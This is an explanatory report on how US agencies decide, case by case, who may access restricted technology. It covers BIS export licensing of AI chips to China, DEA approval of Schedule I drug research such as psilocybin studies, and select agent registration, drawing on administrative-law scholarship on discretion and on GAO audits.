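# How governments have decided, case by case, who may use restricted technology

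## What it means to grant access case by case

Under case-by-case allocation, an official grants or refuses access to a technology by judging each application, instead of applying a rule that settles the answer in advance. The United States government has used this approach for decades for goods and materials that have both ordinary and dangerous uses, where much of the danger depends on who holds them. Three long-running regimes work this way, covering exports of sensitive goods and know-how, research on the most tightly restricted drugs, and laboratory work with certain pathogens and toxins.

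Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, needs an export license before it ships an advanced processor to a Chinese customer. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a stated foreign recipient for a stated use, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant it. Outsiders seldom see the applications because federal law treats them as confidential. On November 19, 2026, however, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish information on applications by Nvidia and its rival AMD. The committee called the release the most detailed in the history of the Act. According to its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the requests covered 3.4 million AI chips for China, and BIS approved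 more than 879,000. The approvals came within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

A psychiatrist who wants to test psilocybin, the hallucinogen in some mushrooms, as a treatment for depression deals with a different office, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In 1970 Congress put psilocybin in Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs in US law, which is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The psychiatrist has to register with the DEA and submit a protocol, a written plan of what the study will do with the drug.

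A university laboratory that wants live anthrax bacteria for vaccine work must follow a third procedure. The bacterium is a select agent, a pathogen or toxin that US law lists as a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The university must register, and everyone who will handle the bacteria must first pass an FBI records check.

### What discretion is

Officials in all three regimes have discretion, which means the law lets them choose among several answers to the same application. One official could approve an application that another would refuse, and both would be acting within the law.

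Lawyers use the word "discretion" loosely. Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, found general agreement that it has something to do with choice, but very little agreement beyond that. The best-known definition comes from Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, who wrote in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that an officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on the officer's power leave the officer "free to make a choice among possible courses of action or inaction." Because Davis refers to "effective" limits, his definition includes choices that the law forbids but nobody will catch. It also includes inaction, so an official who leaves a file in a drawer has made a choice.

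The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose account Christie sets out, distinguished three senses of discretion. An official may have to use judgment because the standard cannot be applied mechanically, as when a reviewer must decide whether a psilocybin protocol has scientific merit. An official may have the last word, so that nobody can reverse the decision even if it is mistaken. Or an official may have no binding standard to apply. Christie uses a football game to show that a final decision can still be wrong. In 1961, the officials wrongly gave Notre Dame another field goal attempt after time had run out against Syracuse. The kick was good, Notre Dame won 17–15, and the result stood.

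Government decisions about security are often final in this way. Cuéllar argues in *Auditing Executive Discretion* that courts defer so heavily in some areas of public security that they have almost no chance of uncovering a problem, though he grants that some decisions benefit from the speed and flexibility that light review allows. Christie's own view is that it makes sense to speak of discretion only where somebody must answer for the choice. On that view, the secrecy of export files is a serious matter, because it is hard to hold officials to account for decisions that nobody else can read.

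The Tulane Law Review article *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"* distinguishes exceeding discretion from abusing it. An agency exceeds its discretion when it makes a choice the law does not allow, and abuses it when it makes an allowed choice for a reason the law forbids. BIS would abuse its discretion, for example, if it approved a chip sale as a favor to a political donor, even if the same sale would have passed on its merits. The license itself would look ordinary, so a list of outcomes without the reasons behind them can rarely prove favoritism in a single case.

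Discretion is easier to see next to the alternatives:

- An eligibility rule is a fixed criterion that decides access without further judgment. Certain criminal convictions, for example, bar a person from select agents, and no official weighs whether this particular person has reformed. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, describes the pure form of a rule as an "authoritative, mandatory, binding, specific, and precise direction" to the decision-maker.
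- An outright ban gives every applicant the same answer, so there is nothing to apply for.
- Rationing by price gives access to whoever pays most. When the government auctions radio frequencies, it does not need an opinion on which bidder deserves them.

### Five places where officials have latitude

Officials can exercise judgment about what needs permission, the standard for granting it, the applicant, the conditions and the timing, as well as whether to approve the application.

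**The controlled list.** Nobody needs a license for an item outside the list, so the government is already deciding who gets access when it chooses what the list covers. Even the government can be unsure what is covered. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a license whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, and adds that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. If there was no gap, those sales had needed licenses all along, but exporters had to guess whether a license was required.

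Export rules can direct the US Bureau of Industry and Security to start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or no presumption, and the same application can be approved under one and denied under another. The decision can also change with policy, even when the item and the destination stay the same. Nvidia designed its H20 processor to fit within US export limits for China. The Trump administration halted its sale there in April 2025, then assured Nvidia three months later that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

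Officials also judge whether the particular recipient, researcher or laboratory is trustworthy and competent. The House records suggest how open to dispute that judgment can be. BIS authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. BIS may have trusted some firms that the Defense Department distrusted, but some approved recipients joined the list only after their licenses had cleared, so the dates have to be checked for each buyer. Officials judge middlemen too. The committee said Nvidia had asked to rely on possible chip-smuggling fronts for some sales.

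For the psilocybin researcher, the same step is closer to peer review. In a review of Davis's book, the sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) pointed out that bureaucracies work by applying rules, while professionals judge individual cases, and ordinarily only fellow professionals may review those judgments. Deciding whether a research plan has merit is a professional judgment made inside a bureaucracy. The rules can require a qualified reviewer, but the reviewer still has to judge the plan.

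An approval usually comes with conditions. A license may cap the quantity, forbid re-export or restrict who may use the item. The DEA can limit a researcher to the drug and the plan in the application, and a select agent registration covers specific organisms in specific rooms. Strict enough conditions can make an approval worth little, and two approved applicants may have received quite different permissions.

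Officials can speed up a license application or let it wait. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals for the H200, another Nvidia AI chip. In *Timing and Transparency in the Administrative State*, Gersen and O'Connell studied a related power, the choice of when to announce a policy. They argue that timing rarely hides a decision, despite agencies' reputation for burying bad news on holidays and weekends, but can make it harder for interest groups and legislators to monitor and respond. Licensing may work differently, but its timing also burdens outsiders, because an applicant who does not know when an answer will come must keep staff, money and customers waiting.

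### Approval, denial and no decision

An approval allows a shipment but does not guarantee that it takes place. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). When the House committee published its totals four months later, it remained unclear how many of the approved chips had arrived. At least in this case, counting approvals therefore overstates how much access people gained.

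An applicant who is denied can contest the decision, change the request or drop the project. A delayed decision blocks the applicant just as a denial would for as long as the delay lasts, so an exporter cannot ship its chips and a researcher cannot start a study. But the applicant has no stated reason to rebut and often no ruling to appeal, and the official never has to defend a refusal.

In the House figures, the 879,868 chips approved are about 26 percent of the 3.4 million requested. The other 2.5 million were not necessarily refused, since some of those requests may have been pending, withdrawn or reduced. The percentage also counts chips rather than applications, so one very large application can outweigh dozens of small ones.

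### Rules against standards

A government might accept all this latitude because rules typically take more work to write than standards, as the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule's content is set before people act ("no chips above this performance level to this country"), while a standard's is set afterwards, when someone applies it ("no exports contrary to national security"). Standards tend to take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply must interpret them and an adjudicator must interpret them again.

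The choice between a detailed rule and a loose standard depends heavily on how many applications it will cover. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard but saves applicants and officials a combined $5,000 per application. The rule would pay for itself after 400 applications. A routine export that thousands of firms make every year is therefore a good candidate for a rule, but a novel experiment with a dangerous organism probably isn't, because nobody may ever propose it again.

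Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Under licensing, the exporter gets an answer before shipping, which is better than learning in court afterwards that the shipment was illegal. But the answer comes after the company has already spent much of the money, on designing the chip and finding the buyer. Similarly, the laboratory may have to build secure rooms before it knows whether it can use them.

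Kaplow argues that how crude a law is doesn't depend on whether its content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterward, as with a standard. A rule can be very detailed, and a standard can be applied with little attention to the facts. The usual complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones is therefore partly a complaint about short rules.

Davis thought the worst injustice occurred where rules gave officials little or no guidance, which left room for emotion and for political or other favoritism. He wanted to abolish unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest, chiefly through rule-making, openness, and supervision and review. He did not want as much control over officials as possible. Remington, in an admiring 1969 review with the same title as the book, took Davis to mean that every government decision has a best point somewhere between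 fixed law and total discretion, and that research should find it.

Reiss, whose review is also titled *Discretionary Justice*, was much less satisfied. He objected that Davis never explained how to find the best point, and that he offered no evidence that unguided discretion had caused the injustices he feared and no comparisons of an agency before and after it changed its methods. Reiss added that rules can also create discretion, since an official who has many of them can choose which one to apply. He also doubted that individual cases were always the right thing to examine, because it is often easier to show that an employer discriminates against a group than to show how it discriminated against one person.

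These objections are fair, and they undermine Davis's confidence more than his proposals. Giving reasons for a refusal may still be a good idea, but we would need evidence to know whether it makes decisions fairer. Schneider's position is the most useful for comparing real regimes. He argues that lawmakers typically choose between different mixtures of rules and discretion, and rarely between one and the other. The three American regimes all mix the two, in noticeably different proportions.

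| Regime | What the government approves | Who decides | By what standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export licensing | A transaction: a stated item, recipient and use | BIS, with other departments reviewing | National security and foreign policy, sometimes with a presumption for or against approval |
| Schedule I research | A researcher with a protocol | DEA, after the Department of Health and Human Services reviews the science | The researcher's qualifications, the merits of the protocol and the public interest |
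| Select agents | An institution and its staff | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, with FBI checks on individuals | Fixed legal bars for individuals; judgment of safety and security for the institution |

The scope of an approval affects how often officials make decisions. An exporter with a new customer may need a new license, so BIS can reassess the same company many times a year. A registered laboratory can run many experiments under one registration, so the government makes most of its judgments when it registers the laboratory.

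Judging whether any of these mixtures is good requires knowing whether applicants with similar requests get similar answers, how long legitimate applicants wait, and how the wait harms them. It also requires knowing whether applicants with money or political connections do better than others with an equally good case, and whether the technology less often reaches people who shouldn't have it than it would under a simpler rule.

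## How an export license is decided

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch its power over exports with both civilian and military uses. Most of the licensing procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995 (Federal Register, *Administration of Export Controls*, 1995). The order specifies which departments may review an application, how long they have, and who decides when they disagree. Congress endorsed this procedure in the 2018 Act, but only in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*). A president could therefore change much of the procedure by signing another order.

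Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell servers full of advanced AI chips to a data-center operator in Malaysia whose customers include a Chinese software developer. The company first has to work out whether it needs a license.

### Whether the sale needs a license

Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods into ten categories, such as electronics. Basic commercial items generally need a license only if they are going to a prohibited use or user, or to an embargoed or sanctioned country, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. An exporter who cannot tell where an item belongs can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has 14 days to answer under its licensing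 regulation, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

Advanced AI chips are on the list, and the Malaysian sale would trigger two requirements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that BIS scheduled for publication on November 19, 2026. The first covers advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to users or uses it never approved. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The second covers data centers anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This requirement exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts to users. If the Chinese customer wanted the servers only for that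 purpose, only the first requirement would apply to the Texas company.

Even specialists can lose track of which requirements are in force. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg dates the license requirement for sales to Chinese-owned buyers outside China to November 2023. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, moved part of that requirement to another section of the regulations. Four months later, BIS announced that it was abandoning the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations until November 2026. These changes help explain why people disagreed about whether sales to those buyers had needed licenses in the meantime.

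A company can also export technology without shipping anything. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. The Texas firm may therefore need a license before it shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer who works in its Austin office. Engineers with green cards are exempt.

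Applications to export technology need extra paperwork. The exporter must describe the technology in enough detail for BIS's technical staff to judge the effect of releasing it, and the recipient must certify that it will not pass the data to nationals of certain countries, according to a notice in the Federal Register. A license to share technology with a foreign company normally also covers that company's permanent, regular employees of other nationalities. BIS can exclude some nationalities with a license condition, which may keep some of the company's engineers from working on a project.

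### Where the review starts

When BIS creates a license requirement, it usually also sets a review policy, such as a presumption of approval or denial. Export regulations use "case by case" in a narrow sense, for reviews that start from neither presumption.

*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, lists several recent policy changes, none of which needed a new statute. In September 2025 BIS began to presume approval for certain exports that support Syria's economic development or its people, such as water and telecommunications equipment. The same month it dropped a presumption of denial for civilian firearms going to 36 "high-risk" countries. In January 2026 it moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the exporter met criteria for security, testing and production.

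Officials can lawfully decide against a presumption, but under a presumption of denial the applicant has to give them a reason to approve the license. The Malaysian data-center sale would get case-by-case review under the November 2026 rule, so the company could not predict much from the policy alone. Whatever the policy, the 2018 Act requires the licensing procedure to provide for denial if an export would have a significant negative impact on the industries that supply the US military.

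### The 90-day clock

Applying is free because the Act forbids fees. Within nine days of registering the application in its electronic system, BIS must check the classification, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. It may also return the application if the sale needs no license.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not want to see certain types. Energy is concerned mainly with nuclear proliferation, and Defense with national security, regional stability and encryption. State has the widest range of interests, including missile technology, terrorism and crime control. It also chairs specialist groups in which the departments discuss missile, nuclear, chemical and biological cases.

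BIS's regulation calls for decisions without referral "to the maximum extent possible." The only detailed breakdown, now old, suggests that this was seldom possible. The Commerce Department referred 83 percent of its applications for review in fiscal year 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2001). Those applications took 54 days on average, compared with 28 for the rest.

A reviewing department has ten days to ask for missing information and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection, so a slow department does not delay the exporter.

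| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 |
| Review | Defense, Energy and State each make a recommendation | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | 14, plus 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of assistant secretaries | 11, plus 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of cabinet secretaries | 11, plus 5 to appeal |
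| President | The President | No stated limit |

The stages before the President add up to 90 days, the overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to the White House. An application can take much longer without anyone missing a deadline, because the clock stops while BIS has the recipient checked abroad, while the State Department seeks a promise from a foreign government about how the buyer will use the goods, and while the applicant gathers information that a reviewer has requested. It also stops when the applicant agrees to a delay.

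Congress said in 2018 that BIS should generally decide license applications within 30 days, but only as a nonbinding "sense of Congress." The average processing time was 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026).

### When the departments disagree

If State and Energy would approve the Malaysian sale with limits on who can rent the servers, but Defense wants to deny it, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The four departments have representatives on the committee, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA send nonvoting members. The applicant can present information in person at an open session.

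The chair of the Operating Committee normally makes the decision alone, after considering the recommendations. In 2018, Congress created an exception that allows the committee to decide by majority vote in cases involving commercial communications satellites, technology for the hottest parts of jet engines, and "emerging or foundational technology." The regulation gives the chair 14 days to decide, but a BIS web page, *Operating Committee (OC)*, describes this as 14 days "on average."

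A department that loses can appeal, but each appeal needs a more senior signature. An official confirmed by the Senate, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first. The head of the department must sign the next and then write to the President. The department has five days to file each appeal to the higher committees and must cite a legal basis.

No department has a veto. Commerce has the most power at the lowest level, the Operating Committee, because it appoints the chair, who makes the decision. The other departments could outvote Commerce on appeal, but a Secretary of Defense is unlikely to start a cabinet-level dispute over an ordinary sale. The chair therefore probably has more influence over routine cases than the right of appeal suggests.

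### Approve, deny or return

An approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. Nearly all the licenses Commerce approved in fiscal 2000 carried conditions. BIS can revoke a license without notice, and a license obtained with a false statement is void from the day of issue.

If BIS intends to deny the application, it must notify the company in writing within five days of deciding. The notice gives the legal basis, the specific concerns (as far as national security and foreign policy permit), any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official to talk to. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS says otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the company then has another 45 days to appeal to the head of BIS.

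BIS can also return the application without action, typically because it contains errors or lacks information. The company may correct and refile it, but BIS treats the new filing as a new application and restarts the review clock. In fiscal 2000 Commerce approved 80 percent of applications, returned 16 percent and denied 4 percent. In fiscal 2023 it approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

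Some exporters in the remaining 15 percent may have corrected a form and received a license the next month. BIS itself has combined denials and returns in public figures. In one data release, it gave a single total of 1,293 licenses, worth $545 billion, that it had denied, revoked or returned, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2024).

### Requirements by private letter

The requirements the Texas company has faced so far are published, but BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter states which items or activities now need a license, how to apply and how BIS will review applications, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). A company that goes ahead without a license risks administrative or criminal penalties, as it would for breaking a published rule.

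BIS also has gentler ways to warn companies, which it described in July 2024 guidance. It can send a "supplier list" letter or a "red flag" letter about risky customers, or make a "Project Guardian" request that a company look out for certain orders. None of these creates a license requirement, but the law firm Venable (2024) points out that BIS will treat a company more harshly in a later enforcement case if the company ignored a red flag letter and shipped anyway.

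The main advantage of an "is informed" letter is speed. BIS can stop a shipment within days, without drafting a rule or revealing its concerns to every other supplier and buyer. The letter can cover goods that previously needed no license. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its October 7 rule on chip exports to China. It also quoted a lawyer named Fischer, who had noticed BIS using the letters more often and complained that the items in them were not on the control list and were "not being treated equally."

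This complaint is serious when competitors sell similar products, because the company with the letter has to apply and wait, while a rival without one can keep shipping until BIS writes to it too or publishes a rule. Outsiders may not know that the two companies face different requirements. The letters are easiest to defend as a stopgap, as in 2022, when a public rule followed within weeks. In June 2026, Commerce also used a letter to control access to two of Anthropic's AI models, and it agreed to lift the export controls by July 1 (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

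### What stays secret, and what courts can review

The 2018 Act requires the government to withhold license applications, the licenses themselves and information about decisions, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The U.S. Code also exempts this material from Freedom of Information Act requests. Officials were refusing such requests long before 2018, as an appeals court case shows. The secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since an application can reveal a company's customers, prices and technology to its competitors. But it also keeps a rejected exporter from looking up whether BIS approved a similar sale by someone else. When BIS revoked eight licenses related to the Chinese company Huawei in early 2024, it did not name the American companies that had held them.

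The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can request any license application, and GAO also has access. A committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The Act provides this route for disclosures like the House committee's release on AI chips in November 2026.

The courts have a much smaller role. The Administrative Procedure Act generally makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets people sue over arbitrary decisions, but Congress exempted most export control functions from both provisions. An exporter therefore cannot ask a judge to overturn a denial on the usual ground that BIS was unreasonable or ignored the evidence. Executive Order 12981 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court either, under the terms of its last section. A company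 can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statutory authority, but such arguments are hard to win. Congress did keep formal hearings for civil penalties, so a company that BIS wants to fine has far more procedural protection than one that loses its largest customer to a license denial.

The exemption also lets BIS put a rule into effect before collecting public comments, which agencies in other fields normally cannot do. The November 2026 chip rule was to take effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterward.

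In August 2025 President Trump signed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which requires Commerce to report to two congressional committees at least once a year. For each application it covers, the report must name the applicant and the end user and list the item, its estimated value, the decision and the date of submission. It must also give the results of end-use checks, official checks that a recipient is genuine and uses the item as promised. The first report was due in August 2026.

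The law changed less than its title suggests. Only the aggregate statistics are public, and Congress could already request everything else, as the law firm Akin noted in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The main difference is that the committees no longer have to ask. Even this limited disclosure worried some exporters. One person told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that a company could sue over a leak, but its reputation would already have suffered.

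The reports cover only recipients that are in an arms-embargoed country and on one of two BIS lists, the Entity List (foreign parties that BIS considers a security or foreign policy risk) or the Military End-User List. A company on the Defense Department's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies is not covered unless BIS has listed it too. The reports do not have to include license conditions, the other departments' recommendations or the date of the decision. A committee would still need to request the files to learn whether BIS had overruled Defense, or how long it had taken to do so.

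### What GAO found in 2025

At the request of Senator Charles Schumer, GAO spent more than a year examining how the system works in practice. Its auditors analyzed budgets and workloads and interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State.

BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal 2013 and 37,943 in fiscal 2023, an increase of 53 percent. Export Administration, the branch that handles licensing, had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. That is roughly 114 applications per position at the start and 174 at the end. The comparison is rough because the branch also writes regulations, and some of its other work shrank, such as requests to classify items, which fell by a third. Part of the increase in applications may also come from certain firearms exports, which BIS took over from the State Department in 2020.

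BIS's appropriation roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, a 52 percent increase after inflation, and the agency gained 182 positions. But 104 of those went to a new office that protects American communications networks from foreign adversaries, and another 76 went to enforcement. In June 2026 two senators introduced a bill to increase BIS's funding and create new technical advisory committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

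The number of licensing staff BIS needs is unclear, and GAO criticized the bureau for not working it out. BIS produced a long-term staffing plan in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not say what had happened to the plan because the employees involved had left. BIS said unpredictable budgets discouraged it from planning more than a year ahead. In 2024 it produced a new assessment that it said was based on a staffing model, but it did not include the model in the material it gave GAO.

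The audit's findings on information sharing are more troubling because they affect the quality of each decision. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, then sends them to the other departments through a classified Defense system. Its background reports on foreign buyers are on a third system, a classified website that only a few people at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials said they did not always know a report existed, so they might not look for it.

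Reviewing officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to send a case into dispute resolution, where BIS would share more information. BIS treats a department that says nothing for 30 days as having no objection, so a department that still needs information has a reason to recommend denial. But this takes up the Operating Committee's time and delays an exporter whose sale may be harmless. It also makes the record misleading, because some recommendations to deny were actually requests for more information. GAO did not report how often this happened, so we can't tell how much it distorts the figures.

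Defense officials also identified seven licenses from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had already agreed on. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS had not told Defense, whose staff discovered the changes when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new applications.

BIS disputed part of this, saying it had ultimately imposed conditions on two of the seven licenses. It acknowledged removing conditions from the other five, but said those conditions had not complied with a memorandum on standard license terms that it sent to the departments in 2014. On three of the five, the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given. On the other two, they concerned items or uses that were not part of the request or did not apply to the sale.

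If the deleted conditions were redundant, as BIS said, removing them may have made little practical difference. Defense also picked out the seven licenses, so they don't show how often BIS does this. But BIS's explanation doesn't address the objection about procedure. Defense said the leaders of both agencies agreed that the memorandum did not allow BIS to remove conditions on its own, and BIS could have said a condition was redundant before deleting it. BIS told GAO that since 2023 it had agreed to send such disagreements to dispute resolution. GAO doubted this would be enough, because the seven licenses had already been through dispute resolution when BIS changed them.

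GAO recommended that Commerce write a long-term staffing plan, give reviewers access to all the relevant information, consult them before changing license conditions, and agree with them on new written guidance about conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond to them further, and GAO's web page for *Export Controls* (2025) lists all four as open.

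## How permission to study Schedule I drugs is decided

Scientists have more legal protection against an unfair refusal than exporters do. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, once the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finds a researcher qualified, the DEA can refuse registration only on grounds listed in the statute. It must first offer a hearing, and the researcher can appeal a refusal to a federal appeals court. But researchers also need a supply of the drug, and the Act gives the DEA much more freedom to decide who may produce it.

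*How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) reports that the Act doesn't define the terms that decide whether a drug belongs in Schedule I, such as "accepted medical use," and that the DEA has long interpreted them strictly. Officials therefore use discretion in deciding which drugs belong on the list, as well as who may study them.

### From protocol to registration

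Suppose the psychiatrist works at a university hospital and wants to test psilocybin in 40 patients with depression. She first needs approval from the university and the state. The DEA "cannot consider an application" without state authority or a specific exemption, according to DEA training slides for researchers. Because her study involves people, she must also file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS. The application generally takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold.

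A researcher who wants to give psilocybin to patients must include a protocol in her application to the DEA. Under the DEA's research regulation, the protocol must state her qualifications, the purpose of the study, the amount of psilocybin, the number of patients, the dose, the location and the precautions against theft. DEA headquarters checks that the application is complete and sends it to the FDA, which decides whether she is competent and whether the protocol has scientific merit. Meanwhile, according to GAO's *Drug Control*, a DEA field office inspects the building and checks the background of everyone who will handle the drug. If she keeps the psilocybin in a safe, it must weigh at least 750 pounds or be fixed to the floor or a wall.

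The FDA reviews a trial twice, first to protect the patients and then to judge the merit of the protocol for the DEA. A researcher may know the first set of reviewers well, but DEA officials told GAO that the second set, the FDA's controlled-substance staff, send any concerns to the DEA and don't contact researchers directly.

Once the FDA has reported, the DEA investigator assigned to the case can approve or deny the application. Grounds for denial include a false statement in the application, a drug felony, the loss of a state license and conduct that makes registration inconsistent with the public interest. The DEA can't refuse simply because it thinks the research isn't worth doing. It has more latitude over security because it must judge whether the locks, alarms and records are good enough.

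The regulation gives the DEA seven days to forward the application, HHS up to 30 days to review a clinical study, and the DEA ten more days to issue the registration, for a total of up to 47 days. R Street's *How a Drug's Schedule I Status Restricts Research* (2023) reports that the process took an average of 95 days from a complete application. DEA officials told GAO that the longest delay typically came earlier, while they waited for applicants to send everything required.

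The registration lasts a year and covers specific drugs and an approved protocol. A scientist who also works with less restricted drugs needs a second registration for Schedules II to V. Until 2025, each principal place of business also needed its own registration, and one large university told GAO that it had to register every building in a psilocybin study. The DEA defended this requirement by saying that someone could steal the drug while staff moved it between buildings.

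If the psychiatrist later needs more psilocybin for the same study, she writes to the DEA. She can buy the extra amount once she has proof that the letter arrived, but she can't use it until the FDA approves the change. If she wants to go beyond the approved study, for example by also treating alcohol addiction, she must file a supplemental protocol, which the agencies review in the same way as the original. This review gives the agencies influence over how the research develops, which an exporter's license usually doesn't. It also discourages researchers from following up surprising results.

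### If the DEA refuses

Before refusing an application, the DEA must issue an "order to show cause," which gives its reasons and invites the applicant to contest them. The applicant can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the DEA but hears evidence from both sides and recommends a decision. The head of the DEA can reject the recommendation. An appeals court can then review the decision but must accept the DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

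Few researchers' cases reach a formal order. According to the Justice Department, the DEA regulates more than two million registrants and issued 135 orders to show cause in fiscal 2025, a record year for its administrative actions. Most of the formal decisions in the DEA's list of notices for July to early December (DEA, 2026) concern doctors, dentists, nurse practitioners and pharmacies. An applicant who gives up while the DEA is still asking for documents never receives an order, so a judge has nothing to review.

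### How many researchers get permission

More than 590 researchers were registered to study Schedule I drugs in December 2017, according to a press release (DEA, 2018). The DEA also said it had approved every researcher who had submitted "a valid research proposal."

The word "valid" makes that apparent 100 percent approval rate hard to interpret. The press release doesn't report how many proposals the agencies found incomplete or without merit, or how many applicants withdrew. It is good evidence that the DEA rarely refused a researcher who had satisfied both agencies, but only weak evidence that the agencies were easy to satisfy.

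GAO later obtained the number of active registrations for each fiscal year. The last row of the table shows the total minus the psilocybin registrations.

| Active Schedule I research registrations | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | March 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All drugs | 693 | 820 | 832 | 804 | 819 | 842 |
| Psilocybin | 32 | 47 | 65 | 100 | 148 | 181 |
| Without psilocybin | 661 | 773 | 767 | 704 | 671 | 661 |

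Psilocybin accounts for all the net growth in registrations since 2018. Registrations for all other drugs rose by 112 in a year and then fell back to their original number. Psilocybin's share of new registrations also grew, from 4 of 153 in fiscal 2018 to 39 of 134 in fiscal 2022. By then, two psilocybin programs had received the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" designation, which speeds up development of promising treatments, so scientists and investors had good reason to put up with the paperwork. The figures don't measure how many other studies the paperwork deterred.

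### Two laws meant to speed things up

In December 2022 President Biden signed the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which created a separate procedure for approving marijuana research. The Attorney General, who delegates these decisions to the DEA, has 60 days after receiving a complete application to approve it or ask for more information. Once the information arrives, the DEA has 30 days to approve or deny the application. Researchers can also revise a marijuana protocol without seeking approval, as long as they don't change the type, quantity or source of the marijuana or how they store, track and administer it.

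Shane Pennington, a lawyer who had called the bill a "counterproductive nightmare," pointed out that nothing happens if the DEA misses a deadline. He wrote in his newsletter that the agency can also keep the countdown from starting by declining to call an application complete, Cannabis Business Times reported. He argued that the law created new paperwork by requiring registration to study some hemp extracts that previously didn't need it. In March 2024, two of the law's sponsors complained that more than 150 research applications were still waiting for an answer from the FDA.

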